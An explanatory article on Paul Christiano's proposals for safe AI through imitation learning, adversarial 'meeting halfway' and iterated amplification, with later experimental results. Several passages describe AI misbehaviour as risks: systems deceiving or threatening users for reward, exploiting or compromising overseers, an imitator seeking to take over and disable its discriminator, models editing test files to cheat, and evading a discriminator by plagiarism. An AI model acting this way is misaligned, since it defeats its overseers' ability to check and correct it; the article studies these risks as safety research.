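# Paul Christiano on imitation as a route to safe AI

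## Why might copying a person make an AI safe, and where does the idea break down?

Imitation learning trains an AI system to behave as a demonstrator, usually a person, would in the same situation. Engineers use it to teach cars to steer and robot arms to grasp. In the 2010s the American computer scientist Paul Christiano asked whether it could also keep a very capable AI safe. A machine that only does what a decent person would do in its place seems unlikely to do anything terrible. Christiano thought the idea was better than it first appears, but he also thought it had a serious flaw that shows up whenever the machine cannot quite do what the person does.

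*Paul Christiano's AI control blog* lists about forty of Christiano's essays, which he described as speculations on the design of safe and efficient AI systems. Many survive as copies on Arbital, a website for explaining technical subjects. By "AI control" he meant getting AI systems to do what people want, to the best of the systems' abilities. In *Scalable AI control*, on Arbital, he described the goal as closing the gap between how well AI systems can serve human values and how well they can serve other values. Such a gap could open if engineers became very good at building systems that pursue simple, measurable objectives, but human values could not be expressed as objectives of that kind.

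Christiano wanted methods that scale, meaning that they keep working as AI systems improve. Neither plain reinforcement learning (RL) nor plain imitation met this standard. In RL, a system learns to choose actions that earn a high score, and it becomes harder to trust as it gets stronger. Suppose the user holds a button that sets the score. A system that plans parties better than its user will learn to write plans that look good to the user, and a more capable one may deceive or threaten the user to get the same reward. Imitation has a milder problem, which is that the demonstrator's abilities limit the system's performance. A car that copies an expert driver will also copy the few hundred milliseconds that a person needs to react to brake lights, however good the learning system becomes. Christiano hoped to raise this limit by giving the demonstrator AI help.

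Christiano's other point of comparison was the approval-directed agent. *Approval directed agents*, on Arbital, introduces a human overseer called Hugh and a machine called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Because Arthur predicts the ratings, Hugh does not have to rate every action himself. Hugh also only has to recognise a good action, not produce one as a demonstrator would. This difference shrinks as Arthur gets better at predicting Hugh, and if Arthur knows exactly what Hugh would say, he does what Hugh would instruct.

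In another essay on Arbital, Christiano grouped approval-directed agents and imitators together as "act-based" agents, along with systems that learn what the user would prefer them to do in the short term. None of them pursues a long-range goal of its own. He argued that they can therefore tolerate errors, because even a very rough model of a person is enough to predict that the person would not kill the user, approve of the killing or want it. He pictured the right behaviour as surrounded by a wide range of good-enough ones, such as asking the user what to do, from which the system and its user could work towards the right one. An act-based agent, however, has only as much foresight as its user.

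### The copycat and the first objections

Christiano called the simplest imitator a "copycat", an agent that predicts what its user would do and does that. *Against mimicry*, on Arbital, presents his case for and against it. The copycat's main attraction, in his words, is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". It will not devise an elaborate plan to take over the world unless its user would do so in its place. The argument can be explained in one sentence, and it doesn't require anyone to list forbidden outcomes or find a formula for human values.

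One objection is that a person is never in the AI's situation. A warehouse robot has wheels and a depth camera, and its user has neither. Christiano's answer was to imagine the user operating the AI by remote control, so that the user's outputs have the same format as the AI's. The user will still know things that the AI's sensors do not pick up, but this becomes part of the prediction problem, because the AI can use only the readings it has to predict what the user would do.

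People are also bad at some of these tasks. Robotic control systems could already do things that a person controlling the motors by hand would find very difficult, and Christiano expected this problem to get worse. He suggested that the AI imitate a person working with another AI. For example, one system might handle basic motions while the person combines them into a complex task, and the record of their joint performance would train the next system.

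A final objection is that predicting a person seems a roundabout way to solve the problems that the person is solving. Christiano replied that a predictor may use any tool that helps. If the user is going to follow a sensible plan, a planning algorithm is a good way to guess it. But a predictor with a planner inside it is no longer a simple recording of past behaviour. Whether that matters for safety has long been disputed. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) is a recent contribution to the dispute.

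The proposal also resembled existing practice. Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, pointed out that much of machine learning already consisted of copying people, although researchers seldom described it that way. Object recognition systems copied the people who labelled the pictures, translation systems copied translators, and voice transcription systems copied transcribers. The main exceptions were RL and game-playing programs that optimize an external score, though he cited a recent result on playing Go by copying experts. He thought these imitators might stop working as they grew, in which case engineers would replace them or add something else, but he did not expect them to become dangerous.

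### The block-stacking robot

The idea breaks down because people and machines are good at different things. A machine may beat people in many respects and still be unable to match them in others, so it will fail to copy them exactly in any rich domain. We then have to decide what counts as the best inexact copy.

*Against mimicry* answers with the example of a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. In 95% of trials the person stacks them in about 3 seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in almost exactly the same way as the person. Anyone watching would want the robot to stack the blocks slowly, but under many natural definitions of the best copy, it should knock the tower over every time.

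Let s be the share of trials in which the robot stacks slowly and succeeds; it fails in the rest. The person never stacks slowly and the robot never stacks fast, so they can only match by failing. The person fails 5% of the time, so if each takes one turn, the chance that they do the same thing is 0.05 × (1 − s). This chance is highest, at 5%, when the robot always fails (s = 0), and drops to 0.25% when the robot succeeds slowly 95% of the time.

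Machine learning more commonly uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence from P to Q is the sum, over all outcomes, of P's probability times the logarithm of the ratio of P's probability to Q's. The order matters a lot. The divergence from P to Q is infinite if P can produce an outcome that Q gives zero probability.

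The divergence from robot to human is infinite if the robot has any chance of succeeding slowly, because the person never does. It is finite only for a robot that always fails, where it equals ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Minimizing it therefore selects the robot that always fails. The divergence from human to robot is infinite for every value of s, because the person stacks fast 95% of the time and the robot never does, so it can't be used to choose s.

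The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the infinities by comparing each of the two distributions with an equal mixture of both and averaging the two KL divergences. It rises steadily with s. It is about 0.593 nats for the robot that always fails and 0.658 for the robot that stacks slowly 95% of the time, so the robot that always fails again scores better, though by a smaller margin.

| Measure | Robot always fails | Robot stacks slowly 95% of the time |
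|---|---|---|
| Chance of matching the person in one trial | 5% | 0.25% |
| KL divergence, robot to human | about 3.0 nats | infinite |
| KL divergence, human to robot | infinite | infinite |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | about 0.593 nats | about 0.658 nats |
| Accuracy of the best single-trial classifier | 97.5% | 97.5% |

The last row is an exception to Christiano's claim that always failing would also make the robot hardest to tell apart from the person. Suppose a judge sees one trial, equally likely to come from either, and has to guess which. The judge can identify the person from a fast tower and the robot from a slow one. After a collapse, the judge should guess "robot", and will be wrong when the person failed, which is 2.5% of all cases. The result is the same for any robot that fails at least 5% of the time, and these robots remain tied if the judge watches more trials. So a plain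 count of correct guesses favours neither the useless robot nor the useful one.

Adversarial imitation rewards the imitator for fooling a discriminator (a model trained to tell its outputs from the demonstrator's) instead of using a plain count. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard version. The discriminator gives each piece of behaviour a score D between 0 and 1, higher when it looks more like a demonstration, and the imitator receives a reward of −log(1 − D). An ideal discriminator would give slow stacking a D of exactly zero, so slow stacking earns nothing, while a collapse always earns something. If a robot currently stacks slowly 95% of the time, a collapse is equally likely to come from the robot or the demonstrator, so D is 0.5 and the reward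 is about 0.69. Training would push that robot away from the behaviour its user wants. Even once the robot fails on every trial, a collapse still earns about 0.05 and a standing tower still earns zero.

Christiano gave a second case in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, on Arbital. A person playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the learning system cannot do. The discriminator learns to classify any player who collects a star as human. The system then focuses on trying to collect stars and scores very few points, even though it could have matched the person's score by other means.

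The measures treat a 10-second tower and a 3-second tower as having nothing in common. If we ignore speed, the only outcomes are standing and fallen, and a robot that stacks slowly but succeeds 95% of the time counts as a perfect copy. This works for blocks because everyone already knows that the extra seconds don't matter, but in other tasks, such as braking a car, they would be crucial. Somebody has to decide which differences count, and in a complex domain that comes close to writing down what people want, which imitation was supposed to make unnecessary. Christiano doubted that there was an easy and principled way around this problem.

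The promise that the AI will never do what the user wouldn't do also has problems. The robot that always fails technically satisfies it, because the person sometimes drops the blocks too, though the robot drops them twenty times as often. The robot people would want violates it in most trials. Christiano concluded that this kind of imitation doesn't guarantee that the promise will hold, and that people should not even want such a guarantee. The system's behavior will depend on how it approximates an objective it cannot meet.

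### Has this happened to real robots?

Roboticists regularly run into versions of this problem. Takebayashi and colleagues tested one similar to the block example in a simulation, where an agent had to travel eight metres to a goal without exceeding its speed limit. It learned from twenty demonstrations along nearly the same path, half of which were too fast for it. With plain adversarial imitation, the agent reached the goal in 15% of 200 test trials. The researchers then added a model that learned from the agent's own experience which movements were possible for it, and gave less weight to demonstrations that did not resemble those movements. Success rose to 90%. The spread of the results suggests that most training runs either worked or failed outright, with about 3 in 20 working under the plain method and 18 in 20 with the added model.

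This confirms that demonstrations a machine cannot reproduce can ruin its performance even when they are mixed with good ones. But the fix would not work for Christiano's robot. His demonstrator never stacks slowly, so there are no slow successes to favour. Worse, the weighting would mark down the fast successes as impossible and leave the collapses at full weight, because the robot can reproduce those.

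On real hardware, Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026), in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, had 15 people demonstrate tasks with a hand-held gripper. In a peg-insertion task the demonstrators' hands often strayed outside the space in which the robot could work, and policies that copied them succeeded in none of 150 trials. (Success reached 90% in the best condition, where demonstrators could see and feel when a motion was beyond the robot and the training also screened out such motions.)

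These experiments raise a difficulty for the block example. If the user works the robot by remote control, as Christiano proposed, the demonstrations will be as slow as the robot, however fast the user's own arms are. Takahashi and colleagues list this as an advantage of remote operation, because it limits the demonstrator to motions that the robot can execute. It seems best, then, to read the example as being about skill and information as well as physical ability. Even with remote control, a person may see something that the robot's sensors miss, or react to a wobble in a way that the robot has not managed to learn.

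### Maximization as a fallback

Christiano's most obvious response was to go back to maximizing something, while still aiming to reproduce human behaviour. One version, called inverse reinforcement learning, infers from the demonstrations what outcome the person was trying to achieve and then pursues it. In the other, a rater scores how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour. A rater would presumably score the slow tower well and the collapse badly, so the robot would learn to stack.

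He called this sensible, and the only response that anyone understood well at the time, but it brings back some of the dangers the copycat was meant to avoid. *In defense of maximization*, on Arbital, describes how a system that looks for the action with the highest approval may find one that the overseer misunderstands, or an argument that persuades by exploiting human weaknesses. In an extreme case, viewing the proposed action could compromise the overseer's computer. Christiano did not think these dangers ruled out the approach. He argued that maximizing approval of single actions is less risky than maximizing over all the consequences, and that the overseer could use other AI systems to look for objections. He still said he would be more comfortable with a system that did not use its ingenuity to exploit its users.

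Approval works for weak systems that cannot fool the user, and imitation works for strong ones that can copy the user accurately. *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, on Arbital, raises the possibility of an AI that meets neither condition because it can manipulate people but cannot imitate them. Christiano therefore thought it worth trying to fix direct imitation by having the person do the task in a way the machine could copy.

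### Cohen's reply

AI safety researcher Michael Cohen was not convinced that much needed fixing. *Just Imitate Humans?* (Cohen, 2019) proposed putting a group of people in a house with a computer, recording what they type in response to what they see, and learning to predict their typing. Many fast copies of the resulting imitator might be able to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI.

In the discussion below the post, Cohen responded to Christiano's essay by saying he did not see why a good approximation to ideal prediction would fail to do what people want. Such a predictor minimizes the KL divergence from human to imitator. Cohen found it easier to think of this as ordinary Bayesian updating, in which evidence gradually shifts belief towards the right account of how the person behaves. He granted that an imitator could fail as the block-stacking robot does if it had too little data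 or approximated ideal prediction badly. Otherwise, it would learn every human ability that it was capable of learning. He regarded the complaint that the robot should just get the blocks stacked as a wish for safe general AI, and accepted that a more capable method would be better if someone showed it was safe.

This is a fairly strong reply for the set-up he had in mind. A computer can press any key that a person can, so it has no limitation like the robot's slow arm. A language predictor also normally gives at least a small probability to every possible text, which keeps the KL divergence finite. But a finite divergence alone does not solve the robot's problem. Suppose the robot can try to stack fast, but the tower stands in only 1% of those attempts. A robot that always hurries is then about 4.2 nats from the person, measured in Cohen's preferred direction. A robot that hurries 5% of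 the time and otherwise stacks slowly and successfully is about 7.2 nats away. By this measure, the robot that always hurries is the better copy, even though 99% of its towers collapse.

Cohen's reply doesn't settle this case because people want a tower built slowly, which the human doesn't do, so it falls outside "everything a human can do". His opening post also assumes that the learner's candidate policies include the true human policy, but in the block example they do not.

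Researchers have now studied what happens without the assumption. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) separates three sources of error: too few demonstrations, imperfect search, and the lack of any policy available to the learner that matches the expert. A better algorithm or more computation does not reduce the third kind of error. The paper proves a guarantee for one algorithm in this setting, but the guarantee depends on how close the nearest available policy comes to the expert. If we apply the paper's distance measure to the outcomes in the block example, the nearest robot is 1.9 away out of a possible 2, so the guarantee is too loose to rule anything out.

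Espinosa-Dice and colleagues also argue that a learner bound to make some mistakes has to interact with its environment to find out which ones are serious. That supports Christiano's diagnosis. The person's demonstrations show how often towers stand and fall, but not that building a tower slowly is a small departure from what the person does and letting it fall is a large one. An imitator that learns only by prediction would have to get that information from somewhere else, such as a rater, a reward, or a demonstrator willing to slow down. Cohen could answer that a clumsy imitator is at least harmless, which is true with toy blocks, but in surgery or flying, a machine that reproduced mainly the expert's failures would be dangerous even without bad intentions.

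## Can a person act in a way that a weaker AI can copy?

Christiano called his repair for imitation "meeting halfway", since the person adapts to what the machine can copy.

The proposal builds on generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A GAN trains two models against each other: a generator that produces samples, such as pictures of faces, and a discriminator that is trained to distinguish them from real ones. If a sample has probability p in the real data and q in the generator's output, the ideal discriminator assigns it a probability p/(p + q) of being real. When the generator matches the data perfectly, this is one half for every sample, so the discriminator does no better than chance. The real data in an ordinary GAN are fixed, so only the generator can reduce the difference between them and its samples. Meeting halfway takes the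 real data from a person, who can also reduce the difference by acting in ways the generator can copy.

### A game for three players

*Mimicry and meeting halfway*, on Arbital, describes the game. Hugh, the human overseer, replaces the real data. Arthur, the AI in training, is the generator, and Eva, a second AI, is the discriminator. In each round, Hugh and Arthur attempt the same task, such as writing an explanation of a given quality, and Eva guesses which of them produced which output. Eva scores 1 and Arthur scores −1 if the guess is correct, and the scores are reversed if it is wrong.

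Hugh must always accomplish the task, but while doing so he tries to make Eva mistake him for Arthur. Arthur knows nothing about the task and only tries to make Eva mistake him for Hugh. Nobody has to write a formal test of success, but Christiano assumed that Eva could learn to tell success from failure.

The players repeat the game until one of them gets stuck. If Eva can't tell Hugh from Arthur, the training has worked. Hugh always succeeds and Eva would notice a failure, so Arthur must be succeeding too. The training fails if Hugh can't do the task in a way that looks like Arthur's work, or if Arthur can't produce anything that looks like Hugh's.

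Christiano thought this arrangement made a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely, because only Hugh thinks about how to affect the world, while Arthur and Eva just play a guessing game. Eva also gives some protection, because Hugh is very unlikely to do anything catastrophic. If Eva recognises a catastrophic action, she will attribute it to Arthur, who then loses the round. The operators can also block any action that Eva rates as probably Arthur's.

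That block may matter more than the payoffs. Suppose Arthur proposes a catastrophe once in 10,000 rounds and is otherwise indistinguishable from Hugh. Eva's average payoff rises from 0 to only 0.0001, too little to affect training much, but a block on single actions could still stop the catastrophe.

Playing the game for every decision would take far too much human labour, so Christiano described a version that rarely consults Hugh. The system usually carries out the action Arthur picks, but it occasionally pauses first, either at random or because another AI suspects a mistake. Hugh then studies the situation without seeing Arthur's choice. He can use other AI assistants and ask Eva, who hasn't seen the choice either, how she will judge. He proposes an action that he would want Arthur to take and that Eva is likely to mistake for Arthur's. Eva sees both actions and guesses which is Arthur's.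 Arthur always chooses as though he will be checked, so a few checks are meant to shape all his decisions. This works only if he generalises well from the checked decisions to the rest.

### What Hugh and Arthur can both do

Christiano described what the scheme can do as the "intersection" of Hugh and Arthur. The intersection can accomplish a task, relative to Eva, if Hugh and Arthur can each accomplish it in such a way that Eva can't tell them apart.

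Training fails exactly when Eva can learn to divide the ways of achieving some task X into a set H, containing only methods Arthur can't learn, and a set A, containing only methods Hugh can't learn. Suppose the game ends with Arthur still failing at X. Hugh always achieves X, and Eva can tell success from failure, so she can tell the two apart. Her classifier attributes some ways of achieving X to Hugh, which form H, and the rest to Arthur, which form A. Arthur can't learn any method in H, and Hugh can't learn any in A, or they would use those methods to fool her. Conversely, if Eva can learn such a division, Hugh has to use methods in H, which Arthur can't learn, so she wins every round.

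The intersection of H and A can be much smaller than either player's abilities. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, both can cross a room, but H and A have no way of moving in common. The intersection also contains no way to complete a project with a hundred necessary steps if there is even one step that Hugh and Arthur can do only in recognisably different ways.

A lot depends on what Eva sees. If she learns only who reached the other side of the room, she can't tell walking from crawling, so the intersection can include crossing the room. But somebody then has to decide that the way of moving doesn't matter, just as somebody had to decide that the block-stacking robot's extra seconds didn't matter.

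### Giving up the star

*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, also on Arbital, compares the scheme with a 2004 algorithm by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, which describes behaviour by a list of features, such as the score in a game. In each round, a classifier searches for a weighted sum of the features that separates the expert from every strategy the learner has tried so far. The learner then uses RL to find a strategy that the classifier classifies as the expert's. The classifier corresponds to Eva and the learner to Arthur.

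Abbeel and Ng assumed that the learner could optimize any such weighted sum as well as the expert could, which guarantees that the learner can eventually match the expert. Christiano was interested in learners that can't optimize as well as the expert, and for them he added a step in which Hugh changes his own behaviour when Arthur fails to fool Eva.

In Christiano's video-game example, Arthur wastes his effort chasing a star that only Hugh can collect. Suppose Hugh collects the star in 60% of games and the two otherwise play alike. Eva identifies Hugh whenever he has the star and guesses at random in the other 40%, so she is right 80% of the time and her average payoff is 0.6. Arthur can't change this, but Hugh can look at Eva's weights, see that she relies on the star, and stop collecting it. Her average payoff then falls to zero. If she finds another difference, he adjusts again. Hugh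 gives up whatever the star was worth, and Arthur learns to play as well as Hugh does without it.

Christiano expected most cases to be harder than this. A person may struggle to move through the game world the way an AI does. The person might then steer an AI-controlled player with commands such as "move to point X", or a program might search for a path that is close to the person's and fools Eva.

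He also pointed out that researchers already adapt to their systems by choosing tasks and methods that the systems can imitate. Takahashi and colleagues did something similar by letting demonstrators see and feel which motions the robot could not make, though the signal came from a model of the robot's limits rather than a discriminator.

### Can Eva recognise success?

If Eva can't tell success from failure, Arthur can match everything she checks and still fail at the task. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, ran into this problem when they trained a language model to fix bugs in Python programs, using 22,000 examples with fixes written by people. When they rewarded the model only for fooling a discriminator, it learned to make small edits, as people do, but its fixes were no more likely to work. When each fix also had to pass tests to earn any reward, accuracy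 rose from 50% to 65% and the edits stayed small. A discriminator can tell directly that an edit is small, but judging whether it works requires understanding the program.

A discriminator that reasons before it answers may do better. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) trained a single language model to be both imitator and discriminator. The discriminator compares an expert's answer with the model's own, reasons in writing, and either picks out the expert's or declares a tie. In one test, the model solved 54.4% of Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. It solved 40.7% after plain imitation and 57.7% when an automatic checker supplied the reward.

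On general mathematics problems, where checking an answer can be as hard as finding it, the method fell further behind the checker (57.5% against 66.2% for the largest model). Removing the critic's written reasoning cut the smallest model's accuracy on these problems from 41.3% to 35.9%, about the level of plain imitation. Adversarial imitation can therefore teach more than style, but only if the discriminator can work out what a good answer is.

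Some evidence also supports Christiano's hope that Eva would discourage bad behaviour. Damani and colleagues gave a model arithmetic puzzles and let it edit the file that tested its answers. Models trained only to pass the test cheated more than 96% of the time. Adding a discriminator cut this to 1%, even though 10% of the demonstrations contained cheating. Cheating rose early in training and then fell, probably because the discriminator learned to recognise it once it was common. Eva would have to recognise catastrophic behaviour before it had happened even once.

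Christiano later raised a case in which even a capable Eva could fail. Suppose Hugh would draw an original picture, while Arthur copies an existing one and makes a few changes. Arthur only has to look at one picture, but to catch him, Eva may have to compare his work with every picture he could have used. If she can't, he is rewarded as much for plagiarising as for drawing something new.

A judge who rates Arthur's work directly could ask to see how he made it, including which pictures he looked at. Eva can't, because she has to guess whether the picture came from Hugh or Arthur, and seeing how Arthur made it would reveal the answer. Christiano considered the problem even harder to solve for imitation than for direct rating, and thought it might be easier to find an alternative to GANs than to solve it.

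The recent experiments work under the same restriction. Damani and colleagues removed the model's written reasoning before showing its bug fixes to the discriminator, and Cai and colleagues' critic receives only final answers. Cai and colleagues also trained models to write poetry. The largest model's poems beat those of human experts in 25.0% of comparisons, compared with 5.9% after plain imitation. However, the judge (GPT-5) was told to focus on literary quality and on how well each poem followed its prompt, so the result doesn't show whether the poems were original.

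### Can Hugh understand Eva?

Hugh needs to know how Eva can tell him apart from Arthur. Christiano suggested that Hugh could learn this by trial and error from detailed feedback, or that engineers could make Eva transparent or train her to explain her judgements. He later acknowledged that finding a method within Arthur's abilities may be much harder than doing the task, because it may take a deep understanding of Arthur's limits. He said it was not at all clear that meeting halfway could work.

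Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, built a discriminator simple enough for a person to read. It describes each answer by eight features, including helpfulness, harmlessness and length, and gives a visible weight to each feature and each pair of features. The weights showed that it treated longer answers as more expert. When the researchers froze this discriminator and trained a model against it, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (word fragments), although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the discriminator usually rated the model's answers as more expert than the experts' own. Updating the discriminator during training kept the average near 648 tokens.

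A person can therefore read a simple Eva and find her mistakes. But this discriminator uses only the eight features the researchers chose. A more capable Eva would be better at recognising success but harder for Hugh to understand, so two of Christiano's requirements are in tension. The demonstrations in this experiment came from an AI model, GPT-5.1, and nobody revised them in response to the weights.

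### Keeping the players matched

Christiano noted that experiments with GANs had shown that Eva and Arthur need to be roughly evenly matched. If Eva wins every round easily, Arthur learns little about which of his attempts came closest.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, found signs of this when they trained small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat by fooling a discriminator. A student with 3 billion parameters scored 48.9 with a discriminator of its own size and 47.8 with one more than twice as large. A 7-billion-parameter student scored 50.8 with the full method, but 49.0 when the discriminator skipped its preliminary training, slightly below the 49.2 from plain imitation. These gaps are small, but the whole range is only 3 points, from 48.7 for the larger student before any of this training to 51.7 for GPT-5-Chat. Damani and colleagues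 handled the problem by pausing the discriminator's training whenever its accuracy reached 80%.

Eva also needs to remember Arthur's earlier strategies. If she trains only against his latest one, he can return to tricks that she has forgotten, and the two can repeat the same cycle. Christiano recommended training her against all the strategies so far, as Abbeel and Ng did. When Cai and colleagues removed their store of past answers, the smallest model's accuracy in mathematics fell from 41.3% to 35.4%. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) extends the method of Ye and colleagues in a similar direction, using persistent comparisons to stabilize the reward from the discriminator.

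### Do easier demonstrations help?

None of these language-model experiments tests Christiano's full game, because the demonstrations stayed fixed while the imitator and discriminator changed. Other researchers have studied the demonstrator's side of the game, but without a discriminator.

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten models of different sizes on worked solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. One set of solutions was long and reflective, and the other was concise. The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests for the six Qwen2.5 models.

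| Parameters in the student model | Trained on long solutions | Trained on short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 |

The smaller students learned more from short solutions and the larger ones from long solutions. Models from the Llama family showed the same pattern. Li and colleagues also concluded that small students tend to learn better from small teachers, but the evidence is weaker, because only three of the ten students did so in the main comparison.

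A demonstrator who simplifies would therefore help a weak imitator but hold back a strong one. Even a weak imitator may do best when some demonstrations are not simplified. The 3-billion-parameter model scored even higher, at 45.9, when one solution in five was long, although more than half of its gain over short solutions alone came from three extra correct answers on one short competition test.

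*Student-Informed Teacher Training* (Messikommer, Xing and colleagues, 2024) came closer to Hugh's role with a teacher that adapts to its student. In one test, a maze, the teacher can tell lava from safe path and the student can't. An ordinary teacher takes a shortcut the student can't copy. The researchers then penalised the teacher for acting differently from a prediction of what the student would do, and it took a longer route that the student could follow. In other tests, a robot arm learned not to block the student's camera, and a drone learned to point its camera forwards so the student could see obstacles. The students' success rates improved in all three settings.

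This method differs from Christiano's proposal in two important ways. The teacher can give up some performance to reduce the penalty, whereas Hugh must always accomplish the task. The teacher is also an AI that learns by maximizing a reward, so an AI does the optimizing that Christiano wanted to leave to a person.

### Is it any better than plain imitation?

Michael Cohen, who had defended plain imitation against the block-stacking example, thought that meeting halfway sounded like the worst of both worlds, or at least no better than imitation. He also worried that Arthur would have an incentive to take over the world and shut Eva off. He qualified this worry because the discriminator in a current GAN affects the generator only through updates, and the generator doesn't model the verdict as depending on the state of the world. He was unsure whether the incentive might reappear in other designs.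 Christiano's claim that nobody in the game optimizes for outside consequences would be false if Arthur planned to influence Eva's verdict through anything other than the output he submits.

Cohen's main objection is right about the scheme's upper limit. The intersection includes only what Hugh can do, so going beyond his abilities depends on giving him AI help. If Arthur can copy everything Hugh does, Hugh has no reason to change his behavior, and the game becomes ordinary adversarial imitation.

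Whether Hugh has to change how he acts for a weaker Arthur depends on whether Arthur can already carry out one of Hugh's usual methods. Ye and colleagues ran a small simulation in which the teacher's outputs formed several clusters and the student could produce only one. Plain imitation spread the student's outputs over the whole range, while adversarial imitation concentrated them where the student could match the teacher. The teacher didn't have to change, because the student could already produce one of its usual behaviours. The only usual behaviour of the demonstrator that the block-stacking robot can match is knocking the tower over. More demonstrations of fast stacking would not help the robot, but if the demonstrator slowed down, it would have a successful attempt to copy.

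## Can an AI trained by imitation go beyond human ability?

Christiano thought the main obstacle to scaling up imitation was that a demonstrator's abilities limit the imitator's. In Arbital's *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, he wrote that the difficulty with imitation is getting the best performance, whereas with most approaches to AI control it is keeping a system well behaved as it becomes more capable.

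His answer was to give the demonstrator AI assistants that had also learned by imitation. Someone demonstrating good chess, for example, might want assistants that evaluate moves and point out what matters in a position. The person would also demonstrate those supporting tasks, so that the next assistants could do them better.

### One turn of the cycle

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of comparing two designs for a city's transit system. A person with several copies of an AI model can ask one to estimate the costs, another to find groups of passengers that each design would serve badly, and another to look for risks. The person then weighs the answers, which involves value judgements as well as facts. This is called amplification because the person and the copies together should make better decisions than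 one copy could alone.

Amplification takes a lot of time and computation, so the next step is distillation. Engineers train a model to immediately give the answer the group would have reached. The person then works with copies of the improved model, the group's answers get better, and the cycle repeats.

One puzzle in the paper has 64 rooms, each with a sign naming the room to visit next, and no two signs name the same room. The task is to work out where a visitor ends up after a given number of moves. The demonstrator can read signs and knows one way to break the question into shorter ones. To find where 13 moves lead, the demonstrator asks the model where 6 moves lead, asks where 6 more lead from there, and then reads one more sign.

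At first the model's answers are useless, so the demonstrator can handle only 2 or 3 moves, by reading the signs. Once the model has learned to answer those questions, the demonstrator can handle 4 to 7 moves with two calls to it. After the next round of training, two calls are enough for 8 to 15. Five rounds of training extend this to 63 moves, although the demonstrator never takes more than three small steps.

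Mistakes can build up too. Suppose each round of training adds its own 1% chance of error, and one wrong sub-answer spoils the result. The model is then right 99% of the time for 2 or 3 moves, but only 73% of the time for 32 moves or more, because there are 31 chances to go wrong. In 2017 Christiano noted that the chance of producing a harmful agent might also grow exponentially over the rounds, and that the amplification step would have to counteract this.

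AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, had already learned in a similar way. Its neural network suggests moves, and a search through possible continuations uses these suggestions to find better ones. The network then learns to predict the search's choices, which makes the next search stronger. The program surpassed the best human players by copying its own slower play. But the rules of Go determine who has won, and nothing comparable exists for transit planning. In Christiano's scheme, the standard for a good answer comes from how the person divides questions and combines answers. He acknowledged that in some domains a mechanical procedure could do the same job, so the person would add only expense.

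### ALBA and iterated distillation and amplification

Christiano set out an explicit version of the cycle, called ALBA, in 2016. It was meant to build up a reward function for RL, and imitation was optional. His slides from January 2017 list three ways for an expert to train the first weak agent: imitation, feedback from the expert, and inverse reinforcement learning. The expert and the agent then work together, thinking for longer, to find better decisions, and the process repeats.

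The general scheme became known as iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), and it leaves the method of distillation open. Developers can train the model to imitate the amplified group or use RL in which the group rates individual actions. Supporters of IDA generally saw imitation as the safest but most limiting choice, because it keeps the model closest to known human behaviour.

Christiano also set targets, not based on measurements, for how much extra computation he would accept in training. If the amplified overseer uses 1,000 times as much computation as the model but runs only once for every 10,000 runs of the model, oversight adds 10% to the computation used in training. If learning the reward and making the model robust add another 10%, the total overhead is 20%, which he said he would be happy with.

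Training a single model continuously would be more efficient than training a series of separate ones, but the model would then help to judge itself. Christiano warned that it might manipulate the reward function into rewarding more manipulation. One remedy he suggested was for the overseer to sometimes consult an older version of the model.

### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and his co-authors tested the cycle on five kinds of puzzle, using imitation for distillation. A hand-written program replaced the person. It could look up simple facts, such as what is written on one sign, and divide each question into easier ones.

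| Puzzle | How the program divides the question | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Find where a number of moves leads | Ask about half the moves, twice | 7,000 |
| Find the value of a variable defined by two others | Ask for both values, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Add up all the values that match a pattern with blanks | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two totals | 10,000 |
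| Find the label attached to a group of linked points | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask from there | 20,000 |
| Find the distance between two points in a network | Find the first step, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |

The number of calls is small because a second neural network learned to predict the program's decisions and then generated the training data in the program's place. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of model directly on correct answers, which took tens of millions of examples. With amplification, the model learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than with direct training, and used about twice as much computation per question.

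This result was encouraging because the model was copying a target that depended on its own changing answers, and nobody gave it the correct answers to the full questions. But Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that it did not show whether people can break down interesting real-world problems, because a programmer had already worked out how to divide these puzzles. In OpenAI's announcement, Christiano and Amodei described their work on this and related methods as preliminary and said that later versions would probably include feedback from people.

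The researchers expected that real problems could be divided too, partly because human organisations often outperform individuals. The division doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies working together do 10% better than one, the model can still learn from them.

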